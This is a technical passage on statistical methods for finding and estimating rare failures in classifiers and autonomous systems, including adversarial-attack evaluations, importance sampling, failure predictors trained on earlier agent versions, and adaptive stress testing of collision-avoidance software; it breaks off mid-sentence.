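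Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, also had to replace labels with probabilities. They call a network robust if, for most pairs of similar inputs, the outputs differ by no more than a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. They use a classifier's class probabilities as its output because the difference between two labels isn't a number. In single precision, these probabilities barely change while the network is very confident, so a classifier could satisfy the definition there and still be moving towards an error.

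The logit margin avoids the rounding, but its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every logit by ten changes a margin of −3.5 to −35 without changing any labels. Splitting is unaffected because it uses only the ranking of the samples. The scale matters when a tester combines the margin with a distance in metres or compares two classifiers, since a classifier with a margin of −35 isn't necessarily safer than one with a margin of −3.5.

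### Distance to the decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the label changes. The distance from an input to the boundary is the smallest change that produces a wrong label, measured in the units of the input, such as decibels of noise or degrees of heading. An engineer can interpret this distance directly, and rescaling the logits doesn't change it. In the one-disturbance example, the distance for a correct run is 4 − x, which contains the same information as the margin.

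Computing this distance, however, requires a separate search for every input. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) does this search using only the classifier's predicted labels. It starts from an input with the wrong label and bisects the line between that input and the original until it is almost on the boundary. It then estimates the direction perpendicular to the boundary, steps that way further into the wrong class, and bisects back towards the original. Each round usually ends at a boundary point closer to the original than the previous one.

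To estimate the direction, the algorithm takes many tiny random steps from the boundary point and asks for the label after each. It keeps a step that gives the wrong label, reverses one that gives the correct label, and averages the results. With two disturbances and a wrong class that lies to the right of a vertical boundary, four steps might give:

| Random step | Label | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
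| (0.6, 0.8) | wrong | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | correct | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | wrong | (0.8, −0.6) |
| (−0.6, −0.8) | correct | (0.6, 0.8) |

The average is (0.7, 0.1), about 8 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0). Labels give information about direction only where they change. Far from the boundary, all four labels would be "correct", and the average would depend only on which steps the algorithm drew.

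The method can't begin without a wrong label. If the tester accepts any input that the classifier calls a missile, a recording of a real missile is enough. The algorithm then looks for the mixture of missile and aircraft closest to the aircraft, although real flights may never produce such a mixture.

Chen and colleagues measured the distance their algorithm reached after a given number of labels. These are medians for one type of network, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

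| Pictures | Target | 1,000 labels | 5,000 labels | 20,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Any wrong class | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | One chosen class | 2.53 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | Any wrong class | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | One chosen class | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

A wrong-class engagement corresponds to the harder target, misclassification as one chosen class. On ImageNet, the distances were still shrinking after 25,000 labels, so a tester who stopped there would overestimate the classifier's distance from an error. An established attack with full access to the network reached an average distance of 0.96 for a chosen class.

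Using this distance as the score for splitting would take an enormous amount of computation. With a population of 10,000 and 1,000 moves per copy, each level requires 10 million scores. A logit margin takes one network evaluation per score, but the distance takes 20,000 labels, so each level would require 200 billion labels. The distance is more practical for examining a few important approaches, or for comparing classifiers whose margins have different scales.

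Random sensor noise can also give the same approach different labels in different runs, and one misleading label can send the bisection the wrong way. *PopSkipJump* (2021) adapts the algorithm to classifiers with random outputs.

### Errors that a score can hide

A search that follows a score and finds no errors may have failed because of the score. The clearest evidence comes from adversarial attacks, which look for a small change to a picture that makes a classifier mislabel it. Many published classifiers are designed to resist such attacks, and their developers report accuracy under attack, the share of test pictures for which the attack finds no wrong label. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, repeated these evaluations with AutoAttack, their combination of four attacks.

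Two of the four climb the same way but follow different scores. They repeatedly change the picture in the direction that raises the score fastest, and adjust the step size automatically. One follows cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The other follows a score of their own, the difference of logits ratio:

−(correct logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

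The denominator removes the arbitrary scale, so multiplying all the logits by ten does not change the ratio. For the two friendly aircraft in the first section, the ratio is −2.6/3.5 = −0.74 with little noise and −0.4/2.6 = −0.15 with more. The ratio needs at least three classes. Of the remaining two attacks, FAB looks for the nearest point with a wrong label, and Square Attack tries random changes without calculating a direction.

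Croce and Hein tested 49 classifiers with fixed outputs. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers for all but one. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 classifiers and more than 30 for eight. These are four of the CIFAR-10 results, listed by network design, with accuracy under attack in per cent:

| Network | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Logits ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
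|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| ResNet-18 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| ResNet-110 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On ResNet-110, the search guided by the logits ratio found a misclassification for every image, while the search guided by cross-entropy found none for nearly nine in ten.

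Rounding explains the ResNet-18 result. The direction in which cross-entropy rises depends on the gap between the correct class's probability and 1, and on the other classes' probabilities. When the logits are very far apart, the gap and the other probabilities all round to zero, and the search has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein divided this network's logits by constants of up to 1,000, which leaves every predicted label unchanged. The same kind of attack then found many more errors.

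The plain logit margin was a better attack objective than cross-entropy but was not fully reliable either. Over 43 classifiers, accuracy under attack averaged 54.0% with cross-entropy, 49.5% with the margin and 48.5% with the logits ratio. On the margin's worst classifier, accuracy was 21 points higher than with the ratio, and the margin never beat the ratio by more than 5 points.

DenseNet-121's output changes in jumps, so its gradient is of little use to an attack, and the random search found the most errors. With more attempts, that search reduced accuracy on a sample of 500 images to 8.0%, compared with the 18.50% reached earlier by all four attacks combined.

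Some of this also applies to splitting. Webb and colleagues' random moves don't need a calculated direction, so splitting can work where a direction vanishes. But if the margin is flat over a large region and then jumps, the intermediate levels don't lead to the failure, and the algorithm may estimate a failure probability of zero for a classifier that does fail. A weapon tester could repeat the search with a second score and with a method that doesn't calculate directions. Even if the results agreed, all the searches could have missed the same errors, and failures outside the classifier, such as a track swap, may not change any of these scores.

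Later work supports combining attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that the same training method gave 51.31% accuracy under a single 50-step attack and 42.43% under AutoAttack. More variety brings diminishing returns. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), an extended version of AutoAttack found wrong labels for only 0.08% more pictures and took over five times as much computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB because it was much less effective on its classifiers, although FAB was one of the attacks that exposed ResNet-110.

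AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of classifiers, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes how the ranking also lists each classifier's best-known accuracy next to its accuracy under AutoAttack, which leaves room for other attacks to find more errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) objects that AutoAttack reduces nearly all ordinary classifiers to below 10% accuracy, so it hardly distinguishes between them, and that earlier research found its changes to pictures easy to detect. An attack can show that an error exists within a given distance, but not how often it would occur in use.

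### A smoothed failure indicator

Importance sampling can also use the margin to approach a rare failure in stages. The ordinary cross-entropy method, which shares only its name with the score above, learns only from the runs closest to failure. An improved version gives every run some weight. In *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, Gao and Karniadakis (2025) explain how the improved version weights the runs, and they extend it.

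Failure normally counts as 1 and a correct run as 0. The improved method replaces this jump with a smooth curve, Φ(−g/σ). Here g is a safety margin that is zero or less in a failure, Φ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below a given value, and σ sets how gradual the curve is. In the example g is 4 − x, and the curve gives these values:

| σ | x = 0 | x = 2 | x = 3.9 | x = 4.1 | Centre of the target distribution |
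|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.023 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.00003 | 0.023 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 4.0 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.2 |

Multiplying the nominal distribution by the curve gives the target distribution for each round, and the last column shows its mean. With σ = 2, the target is only slightly shifted from the nominal distribution, so ordinary runs are enough to fit a proposal to it. The method draws the next runs from that proposal, reduces σ and fits again. The size of each reduction depends on how uneven the weights of the runs would become, since a few very large weights would make the fit unstable. The method stops when the curve is close enough to the original jump, then estimates the failure probability by ordinary importance sampling.

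Gao and Karniadakis's extension is meant for very small probabilities and systems with several failure regions. Their proposal distribution is a mixture that typically starts with 20 components, and the algorithm removes those it doesn't need. They add one heavy-tailed component to produce extreme disturbances more often, and reduce its share over time. In their numerical tests, the method converged faster and gave more accurate estimates than the version without these changes.

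The smooth curve can't turn a pass/fail label into a graded score. If the tester has only the label and sets g to +1 for a correct run and −1 for a failure, then with σ = 1 a correct run gets 0.16 and a failure gets 0.84. A first batch of 1,000 runs from the example will probably contain no failures. Every run then gets 0.16, whether x was −2 or 3.9, so the fitted proposal is roughly the nominal distribution. Reducing σ lowers all the values equally and doesn't change the proposal.

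## Learning where failures lie from pass-or-fail results

A tester who sees only whether each run passed or failed can still learn which conditions are dangerous if some runs fail. A mature system rarely fails, but its earlier versions failed more often, and the developers usually have the records. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used such records at DeepMind to test two simulated agents, which are neural networks that learned by trial and error to control a car or a body.

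### Failures from weaker versions

The first agent drives a car in a racing game and fails if it hits a wall. Its starting condition is the shape of the track, described by twelve numbers. The second keeps a jointed humanoid body standing and fails if the head drops below 0.7 metres. Its starting condition is a pose. The same track or pose can lead to different outcomes because the agent and its surroundings contain randomness that the tester can't see or control.

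Each starting condition x therefore has a failure probability f(x) between 0 and 1, which could serve as the graded measure that a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't provide. A failure-probability predictor is a network trained to estimate f(x). The final humanoid's own runs would include far too few falls to train one. That agent fell about once in 110,000 runs, so even running it as many times as its entire training took, fewer than 300,000 runs, would yield only two or three falls.

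Uesato and colleagues trained the predictor on records from the agents' training. Each record contains a starting condition, the outcome and a description of the agent's version. The description gives how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise the training procedure was adding to the agent's movements. They left out records from the earliest part of training, when the agents failed very often. To get predictions for the final version, the tester sets the version inputs to "end of training" and "no noise".

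They use a simple case to explain why this could work. Suppose the failure probability is a product g(x) × h(version), where g is the difficulty of the starting condition and h is the weakness of the version. A version that fails 100 times as often provides 100 times as many failures to learn g from. The predictor may get h badly wrong for the final version, but the error multiplies all its predictions by the same factor, so the comparison between starting conditions doesn't change.

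In the first section's example, the final classifier calls a friendly aircraft a missile when x exceeds 4. Suppose an earlier version made the same mistake whenever x exceeded 2. It would fail in 2.3% of runs, about 700 times as often as the final version, so 10,000 runs would give about 230 wrong labels. All of them would have x above 2, so the tester would know to search toward larger x.

### Finding one failure

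If the tester knew f exactly, the fastest search would run the single most dangerous starting condition again and again until it failed. A learned predictor may be wrong at exactly that point, so Uesato and colleagues spread the search out:

1. Draw 1,000 tracks or 10,000 poses from the nominal distribution.
2. Compute the predicted failure probability of each.
3. Simulate only the one with the highest prediction.
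4. If it passes, start again with a new draw.

Drawing and scoring a pose takes little computation compared with simulating it. In the running example, a predictor that ranks higher values of x as more dangerous selects the highest of 10,000 draws, which exceeds 4 about 27% of the time. The search then needs about four simulated runs on average, compared with 32,000 for random testing. If the predictor has learned only that failures lie above 2, and scores all values above 2 equally, the search needs about 700. Records from versions that fail above 2.5 or 3 would help the predictor rank those values.

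The authors tested five agents of each kind. These are the median numbers of runs needed to find a failure, with the range over the five agents in brackets:

| Agent | Predictor | Random testing | Replaying training failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | 1,000 (200–2,700) | No failures found |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) |

For the humanoid, the expected search time fell from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. The number of candidates drawn per round mattered much less than having a predictor. With a tenth as many candidates, the medians rose to 23 runs for driving and 173 for the humanoid.

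In the last column, the tester uses the same records more simply, by rerunning the starting conditions that caused failures during training, latest first. One of the five humanoids passed every rerun, so the tester had to go back to random testing, even though that humanoid still fell from other poses. The driving agents had trained on sharper bends than the test allowed, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on valid test tracks, and none of those tracks caused a crash when rerun. Unlike replay, the predictor can flag new conditions that resemble past failures.

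Uesato and colleagues did not compare their search with the cross-entropy method or subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, because they expected neither to work well with a binary score. They say the cross-entropy method would need far more than 300,000 runs to fit a good proposal distribution for the final humanoid.

That argument is right for a tester who has only the verdict, but the verdicts in these two simulations are based on continuous margins, the humanoid's lowest head height and the car's smallest distance from the wall. The experiment therefore shows how to search without a margin, but leaves open whether the predictor would beat a method that uses one. Having only the verdict is more realistic for an outside tester looking for wrong labels.

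### Why the best proposal uses a square root

To estimate the failure probability, the tester can use the predictor to build a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The failure distribution is the ideal proposal when a disturbance always leads to the same outcome, as in the first section, but not when outcomes are random.

As before, a failing run has the weight p(x)/q(x), where p is the nominal density and q the proposal. A run at x now fails only with probability f(x), so the mean square of a weighted result is

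∫ (p(x)/q(x))² f(x) q(x) dx = ∫ p(x)² f(x)/q(x) dx

The estimate is most precise when this integral is smallest. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the integral is at least the square of ∫ p(x)√f(x) dx, and it equals this bound when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). The best proposal therefore weights the nominal density by the square root of the failure probability. If f is always 0 or 1, √f equals f and the proposal is again the failure distribution.

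Suppose 1% of friendly aircraft approach through radar clutter, where the classifier mislabels 4% of them, and the rest approach through clear air, where it mislabels one in 10,000. The overall probability is 0.01 × 0.04 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0005, and clear air accounts for a fifth of it. A tester could divide the runs in three ways:

| Proposal | Runs in clutter | Runs in clear air | Runs for a 10% error |
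|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 1% | 99% | 200,000 |
| Nominal × f | 80% | 20% | 200,000 |
| Nominal × √f | 17% | 83% | 57,000 |

The second row follows the failure distribution and is no better than random testing. It puts only about 2,000 of 10,000 runs in clear air, where failures are so rare that those runs would most likely contain none, and the estimate would then miss a fifth of the total. The square root gives clear air enough runs to measure its failures while still sampling clutter 17 times as often as random testing does.

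Sampling from this proposal is simple:

1. Draw a starting condition from the nominal distribution.
2. Keep it with probability √f(x). Otherwise discard it without simulating anything and draw again.
3. Simulate the ones kept, and add 1/√f(x) to a running total for each failure.
4. Divide the total by the number of simulated runs and multiply by the average of √f over a large number of fresh draws.

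In the clutter example, that average is 0.0119. A failure in clutter therefore counts as 0.0119/0.2, or 0.06, and one in clear air as 0.0119/0.01, or 1.19. A wrong predictor makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as f is above zero wherever the system can fail. The tester can also replace the square root with another power. A higher power may work better if the predictor overestimates the failure probability, and a lower one if it underestimates.

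They then counted how many runs each method needed for its estimate to fall within a factor of three of the truth 95% of the time:

| Agent | With the predictor | Random testing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 750 | 11,000 |
| Humanoid | 15,000 | 510,000 |

The gains in estimation are about 14-fold and 34-fold, much smaller than the 198-fold and 3,100-fold gains in finding a failure. A search can stay among the few poses with the highest predicted risk, but an estimate also has to account for falls from poses predicted to be fairly safe.

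Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of the estimates as evidence of good coverage, since neglecting a kind of failure would make the weights, and therefore the results, vary wildly. They could check the accuracy because they had measured the true probabilities with 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, but a weapon tester able to do such a check would not need the predictor.

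The estimates can also help a tester choose between versions. In a comparison of 50 humanoids saved at different points in training, random testing had found no failure in 36 by the end of the evaluation, so it gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version chosen with the predictor fell less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing. The latest version was not always the most reliable, so releasing it by default could have made the system worse.

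### What carries over to the final version

The method assumes that the final version fails in ways related to those of its predecessors. This is certain for some changes, such as raising the descent threshold from 6 to 9 degrees in the invented missile criteria of the Patriot section. That change only makes the software stricter. Every track that meets the new criteria also met the old ones, so the old version's wrong labels include all of the new version's. A predictor trained on the old version might waste runs between 6 and 9 degrees, but it would not miss a failure.

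Retraining a neural classifier gives no such assurance. Suppose the earlier version of the running example failed only above 2, but the final one fails above 4 and below −4 because the last round of training introduced a new weakness. The true failure probability is 6.3 in 100,000. If the predictor gives 1 above 2 and 0.0001 elsewhere, a campaign of 10,000 simulated runs will find about ten failures above 4. It has a 91% chance of finding none below −4, in which case its estimate will typically be about half the true value, though the ten failures would make the campaign look successful.

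Changes outside the classifier can have the same effect. New tracking software might start to swap tracks, which no record of the old version would show. The predictor can also learn only from the conditions that the developers recorded. If they never noted whether an aircraft's transponder was working, the predictor can't learn that failures are more likely when it isn't.

Evidence from coding agents (language models that repair software) partly supports the assumption. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) reports that these agents largely behave as if each attempt succeeds at random, with a probability that depends only on the task and the model. A predictor given only the starting condition and the version would then have nearly all the useful information. However, the probability could still depend on the combination of task and model, with one model failing on tasks that another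 usually solves. These agents also fail often, so the result may not apply to rare errors.

The same paper warns that a predictor can score well on pooled results merely by recognising hard tasks. A weapon tester who pools results across versions could have a similar problem. Early versions fail in almost all conditions and late ones in almost none, so a predictor can predict most results correctly from the version alone. The tester should check that the predictor also ranks conditions correctly within a single late version.

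A tester who has no old versions might make some by degrading the current one. The noise in the humanoid's training records had this effect. In the running example, adding an independent standard normal error to x before classification would make wrong labels about 74 times as common, and they would still lie on the correct side. But the degraded system might also make errors that the real one never makes.

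### Guarding against a wrong predictor

Uesato and colleagues use several safeguards to keep the predictor from rating a dangerous condition as safe. Training on weaker agents usually makes it overestimate the risk, so some runs are wasted but few failures are missed. For the humanoid, they also designed the predictor to err towards high risk on unfamiliar poses. It compares each pose with its 32 nearest neighbours in the training records and takes a weighted average of their outcomes. When none of them is close, the prediction moves towards one half, which is very high for an agent that falls once in 110,000 runs.

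Their last safeguard is to run random testing alongside the predictor. If random testing finds several failures, the tester uses its estimate. Otherwise, the tester uses the predictor's. This takes at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. But it would rarely expose the new weakness in the example above, because 10,000 random runs have a 53% chance of finding no failures and seldom find several.

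A defensive mixture combines the two kinds of sampling in a single proposal. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their runs from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the nominal distribution. If s(x) is the density of the first, the weight of a run is

w(x) = p(x) / (α s(x) + (1 − α) p(x)) ≤ 1/(1 − α)

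The bound holds because the denominator is at least (1 − α)p(x). With α = 0.5, no run counts for more than two ordinary ones, however badly the tester misjudges where the failures are.

Without such a bound, a single unexpected failure can ruin an estimate. Suppose the predictor in the running example assigns a probability of one in 100 million, instead of one in 10,000, to conditions below 2. A failure below −4 would then have a weight of about 228. In a campaign of 10,000 runs, that one failure would raise the estimate to over 2%, hundreds of times the true value. The defensive mixture prevents this, but it doesn't make the failure much easier to find. With α = 0.5, the same number of runs would still miss everything below −4 about 85% of the time.

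Dietrich and colleagues use the bounded weights to certify sets of starting conditions. A simplified model says that every start in the set is safe, and they calculate an upper limit on the probability that a more realistic simulation fails. With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)) × 1/(1 − α)

where Z is the average weighted result, V its sample variance and N the number of runs. The last term is the price of allowing for failures that the runs have missed, and it can be high. With 10,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.0017 even if no run fails. Random testing with no failures in 10,000 runs gives a limit of 0.0003.

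The mixture therefore helps only when it makes the middle term much smaller. It did so in a test with a car braking behind another. The simplified model assumed braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulation allowed only 3, so starts near the edge of the set led to collisions. The gap between the calculated limit and the true probability, 0.00845, shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing. At that slower rate, ten times as many runs narrowed the gap only about threefold.

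The mixture brought little benefit in the second test, which used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the limit was 0.0138 with the mixture and 0.0143 with random testing, while the true value was about 0.0137. The region the authors had marked as prone to failure left out some of the failures. They chose α = 0.15 because giving an inaccurate region a larger share would have reduced the benefit.

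### When there are no weaker versions

Dietrich and colleagues found their failure regions by fitting a statistical model to the simulation's own pass-or-fail results, without using weaker versions. They mostly tested points where the model's prediction was near one half or very uncertain. Moss (2021), in *Algorithms for Efficient Validation of Black-Box Systems*, did something similar with a network that reads handwritten digits. A second network learns from the errors found so far, such as a 7 read as a 1, and selects the pictures to test next. Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2021), in *Rare Event Failure Test Case Generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, divide the inputs into regions of high and low failure probability and search mostly in the high-probability regions. All such methods need some failures to learn from.

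Mullins (2018), in *Adaptive Sampling Methods for Testing Autonomous Systems*, searched for scenarios where a small change alters the outcome of an unmanned underwater vehicle's mission. The outcome only has to be a category, such as "returned home" or "hit an obstacle", and needs no margin. Scenarios near a boundary between two categories help developers because they show which condition changed the vehicle's decision.

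The algorithm starts with a batch of random scenarios and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose many new scenarios at random, without simulating them.
2. For each one, find the nearest scenarios already simulated.
3. Calculate the share of pairs among those neighbours that had different outcomes.
4. Multiply this share by the average distance to the neighbours. Tester-chosen powers can give one of the two factors more influence.
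5. Simulate the proposals with the highest scores and add the results to the record.

The first factor draws the search towards boundaries, and the second stops it from testing the same stretch over and over. Here are three invented proposals for the weapon example, each with five neighbours:

| Neighbours' labels | Share of pairs that differ | Average distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 friendly, 2 missile | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
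| 4 friendly, 1 missile | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| 5 friendly | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |

The search would simulate the second proposal, which lies near a boundary the search has hardly explored. The third scores zero however far it is from any earlier run. If the first batch contains no wrong label, every proposal scores zero, and the search again chooses at random.

However, Mullins spreads the first batch evenly over the range of each parameter rather than sampling from the nominal distribution, so the batch includes many extreme conditions. If x in the running example can lie anywhere between −6 and 6, one run in six gives a wrong label, and the search would soon find a correct run just below 4 and a failure just above it. The tester could then centre an importance-sampling proposal there and estimate the failure probability with about 450 more runs, as in the first section. This advantage disappears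 when a failure needs several unusual conditions at once. If five parameters must each be in the most extreme tenth of their range, only one in 100,000 evenly drawn runs fails.

Mullins first tested the algorithm on artificial functions with known boundaries. In one with three inputs and five outcome categories, 12.2% of the first 3,000 samples fell close to a boundary, compared with 3.5% for an evenly spread set. Adding up to ten inputs that had no effect on the outcome cut the share of samples near a boundary by about 90%, because these inputs made similar scenarios look far apart. Mullins then estimated how strongly each input affects the outcome and shrank the distances along the unimportant ones, which reduced the loss to about 15%.

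Random outcomes also weaken the search. A blurred boundary does little harm until the blur covers most of the range. Errors scattered everywhere do more harm because each isolated error looks like a new boundary. Performance dropped steeply as the rate of these errors rose to 10%, but the search still did better than even sampling. A classifier whose label occasionally flips because of sensor noise would cause the same problem.

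### An underwater vehicle in simulation and at sea

The main simulation study used a mission with 18 variable parameters. The vehicle had to survey three areas, surface in a set place and time window to transmit its data, avoid obstacles and a forbidden zone, and return to a recovery point. Mullins sorted the runs into four categories by whether the vehicle met its mission objectives, its safety rules, both or neither.

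He collected over 850,000 valid runs with the algorithm and about as many with even sampling. With the algorithm, pairs on the most common boundary were 20% less frequent, and pairs on each of the other boundaries were at least 50% more frequent. The average distance to a boundary was about 10% shorter. These are modest gains for so many runs, and the study provides little evidence about rare failures, because the developers had given the vehicle poor decision-making to produce a good mix of outcomes.

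Two neighbouring scenarios differed mainly in the length of the transmission window. With the longer window, the vehicle spent its fuel trying to get past a barrier and failed to finish the mission. With the shorter one, it left earlier to transmit and had enough fuel to finish, but ran low on the way home and cut through the forbidden zone. A tester who saw only the second run might have blamed the navigation software and missed the effect of the window.

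Outcome categories can also hide a change in behaviour. Mullins ran 40,000 simpler scenarios ten times each, with random currents and navigation errors. In one scenario, the vehicle sometimes turned back early because it estimated that it had too little fuel to travel against the current. The scenario's success rate hardly stood out, but the vehicle's closest distance to the survey area varied sharply between runs. Someone testing a weapon could learn more from the same search by recording more categories, such as "briefly labelled a missile, no launch". Such runs are more common than launches and lie between launches and correct runs.

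In November 2017 Mullins and his colleagues took five boundary pairs to a US Navy test range at Keyport. They had selected the pairs from about 123,000 simulated runs of a smaller mission with 13 parameters. Before the trials, they simulated 2,000 slight variations of each scenario and found that some of the scenarios lay much closer to a boundary than the first search had suggested. For two of the pairs, they also prepared versions with the two scenarios further apart, in case the originals failed.

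| Decision tested | Result at sea |
|---|---|
| Continue to a waypoint close to a forbidden zone | Matched the simulation |
| Abandon a waypoint close to a forbidden zone | Decision changed as predicted, but the rest of the route differed |
| Cut the survey short to transmit in time | Needed the version with a wider gap |
| Resume the survey after transmitting | Needed a lower battery level, and the vehicle then returned earlier than predicted |
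| Transmit before surveying | Matched the simulation, with one run of each scenario because of bad weather |

The tidal data in the simulation had almost no relation to the real currents, and the vehicle moved at a different speed than in the simulation. Both errors shifted the boundaries, so in the third and fourth pairs the two original scenarios were on the same side. A weapon tester could make a similar comparison by flying a friendly aircraft along both routes of a pair, past a radar with no missiles loaded, and recording the label each time. If both flights got the same label, the tester would know that the simulated boundary was in the wrong place and that a failure probability calculated from it would be wrong too.

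## Adaptive stress testing of perception: searching for the most likely failure

Two test flights on either side of a boundary show which condition changes the outcome, but not how likely either flight is in service. Adaptive stress testing searches for the failure that is most likely to occur in use. At each time step of a run, a reinforcement-learning agent picks the next disturbance. The agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total reward. Choosing disturbances step by step suits systems that follow objects over time, because several mild disturbances in a row may cause an error that none of them would cause alone.

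### The reward, term by term

The tester tells the agent what to look for through the reward. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, build it from these terms:

| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run reaches a failure | 0 |
| Any step before the run ends | the log-probability of that step's disturbance |
| The run ends without a failure | −α, a large penalty |
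| The run ends without a failure (optional) | a further −β × the distance from failure |

The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, and adding log-probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A failing run's total reward is therefore the log-probability of the whole run, if the disturbances are independent from one step to the next.

The first section's example, spread over four seconds, shows the effect of each term. Each second has its own disturbance from a standard normal distribution, and the classifier calls the friendly aircraft a missile if the four disturbances add up to 8 or more. The failure probability is again 3.2 in 100,000. The log-density of a disturbance x is −x²/2 plus a constant, which the table omits because it is the same for every run. The penalty α is 1,000, the weight β is 10, and the distance from failure is 8 minus the sum of the disturbances.

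| Disturbances | Sum | Label | Log-density | Total reward without the distance | Total reward with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | missile | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | missile | −18 | −18 | −18 |
| 8, 0, 0, 0 | 8 | missile | −32 | −32 | −32 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | friendly | 0 | −1,000 | −1,080 |
| 1, 2, 2, 2 | 7 | friendly | −6.5 | −1,006.5 | −1,016.5 |

The reward ranks the three failures correctly by likelihood. Four disturbances of 2 are about 22,000 times as likely as four of 3, and far more likely than a single disturbance of 8. The penalty α only has to be larger than the amount the reward subtracts for the disturbances in an unlikely failure. If α were 5, a correct run with no disturbances would score −5, higher than every failure in the table.

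Without the distance term, the reward ranks the two correct runs in the wrong order. The run with a sum of 7 nearly went wrong, yet it scores lower than the run with no disturbance because its disturbances are less likely. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) warn in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* that a mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so a reward for likely ones may lead the agent away from failures. The agent has no failures to rank until it finds one by chance.

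With the distance term, the run with a sum of 7 scores higher, as it should, but the weight β has to be large enough. If β is 1, the correct run with the highest reward has four disturbances of 1, and an agent that only accepts increases in reward would stop there, halfway to a failure. If β is above 2, the reward rises all the way to a sum of 8.

Driving tests usually have an obvious measure of distance to failure. In a simulation of a pedestrian crossing in front of a car, Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, penalized the agent 100,000 for a run without a collision, plus 10,000 for every metre left between the car and the pedestrian. The documentation of AdaStress, a software package for these tests, recommends supplying a distance to failure where possible. For a wrong-class engagement, the logit margin could serve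 as that distance, but a tester who sees only the label has to omit the distance term.

Koren and Kochenderfer's 2020 paper searches for failures without a continuous margin by adapting Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on a video game with very rare rewards. The algorithm keeps a pool of situations it has already reached, each defined in their version by a time step and a rounded disturbance. It picks one, favouring those it has rarely used and those with high estimated rewards, replays the disturbances that led there and explores from that point. It found collisions in pedestrian scenarios where their earlier agents had found none. A second stage looks for a more likely version of the failure by retraining an agent from the last step of the failing run, then from the step before, and so on back to the start.

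### Miss distance in the aircraft tests

Adaptive stress testing was first used to test ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) defines a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, the limits given in the first section.

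Accounts of the reward in these tests differ. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer list the aircraft work as an example with an infinite penalty and no distance term. Lee and colleagues do introduce that reward in the 2015 paper, but they then replace the infinite penalty because every run without a near-collision scores minus infinity, which leaves the search "largely just using Monte Carlo", that is, random testing. The new penalty depends on miss distance, the distance between the aircraft at their closest point, and they write that they used it in all their ACAS X experiments. *Adaptive Stress Testing*, the fuller 2018 account by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, also includes miss distance in the reward. The aircraft results therefore depend on a graded measure and don't show what the method can do without one.

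Even this measure doesn't match the failure exactly. Two aircraft, one 300 feet directly above the other, have a smaller miss distance than two at the same height 480 feet apart, but only the second pair counts as a near-collision. The search still worked because aircraft with a smaller miss distance are usually closer to a near-collision.

The testers received ACAS X as a compiled program and could not read or set its internal state. Their agent therefore chose random seeds, the numbers that start a simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the agent can return to any point by replaying them. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of seed sequences:

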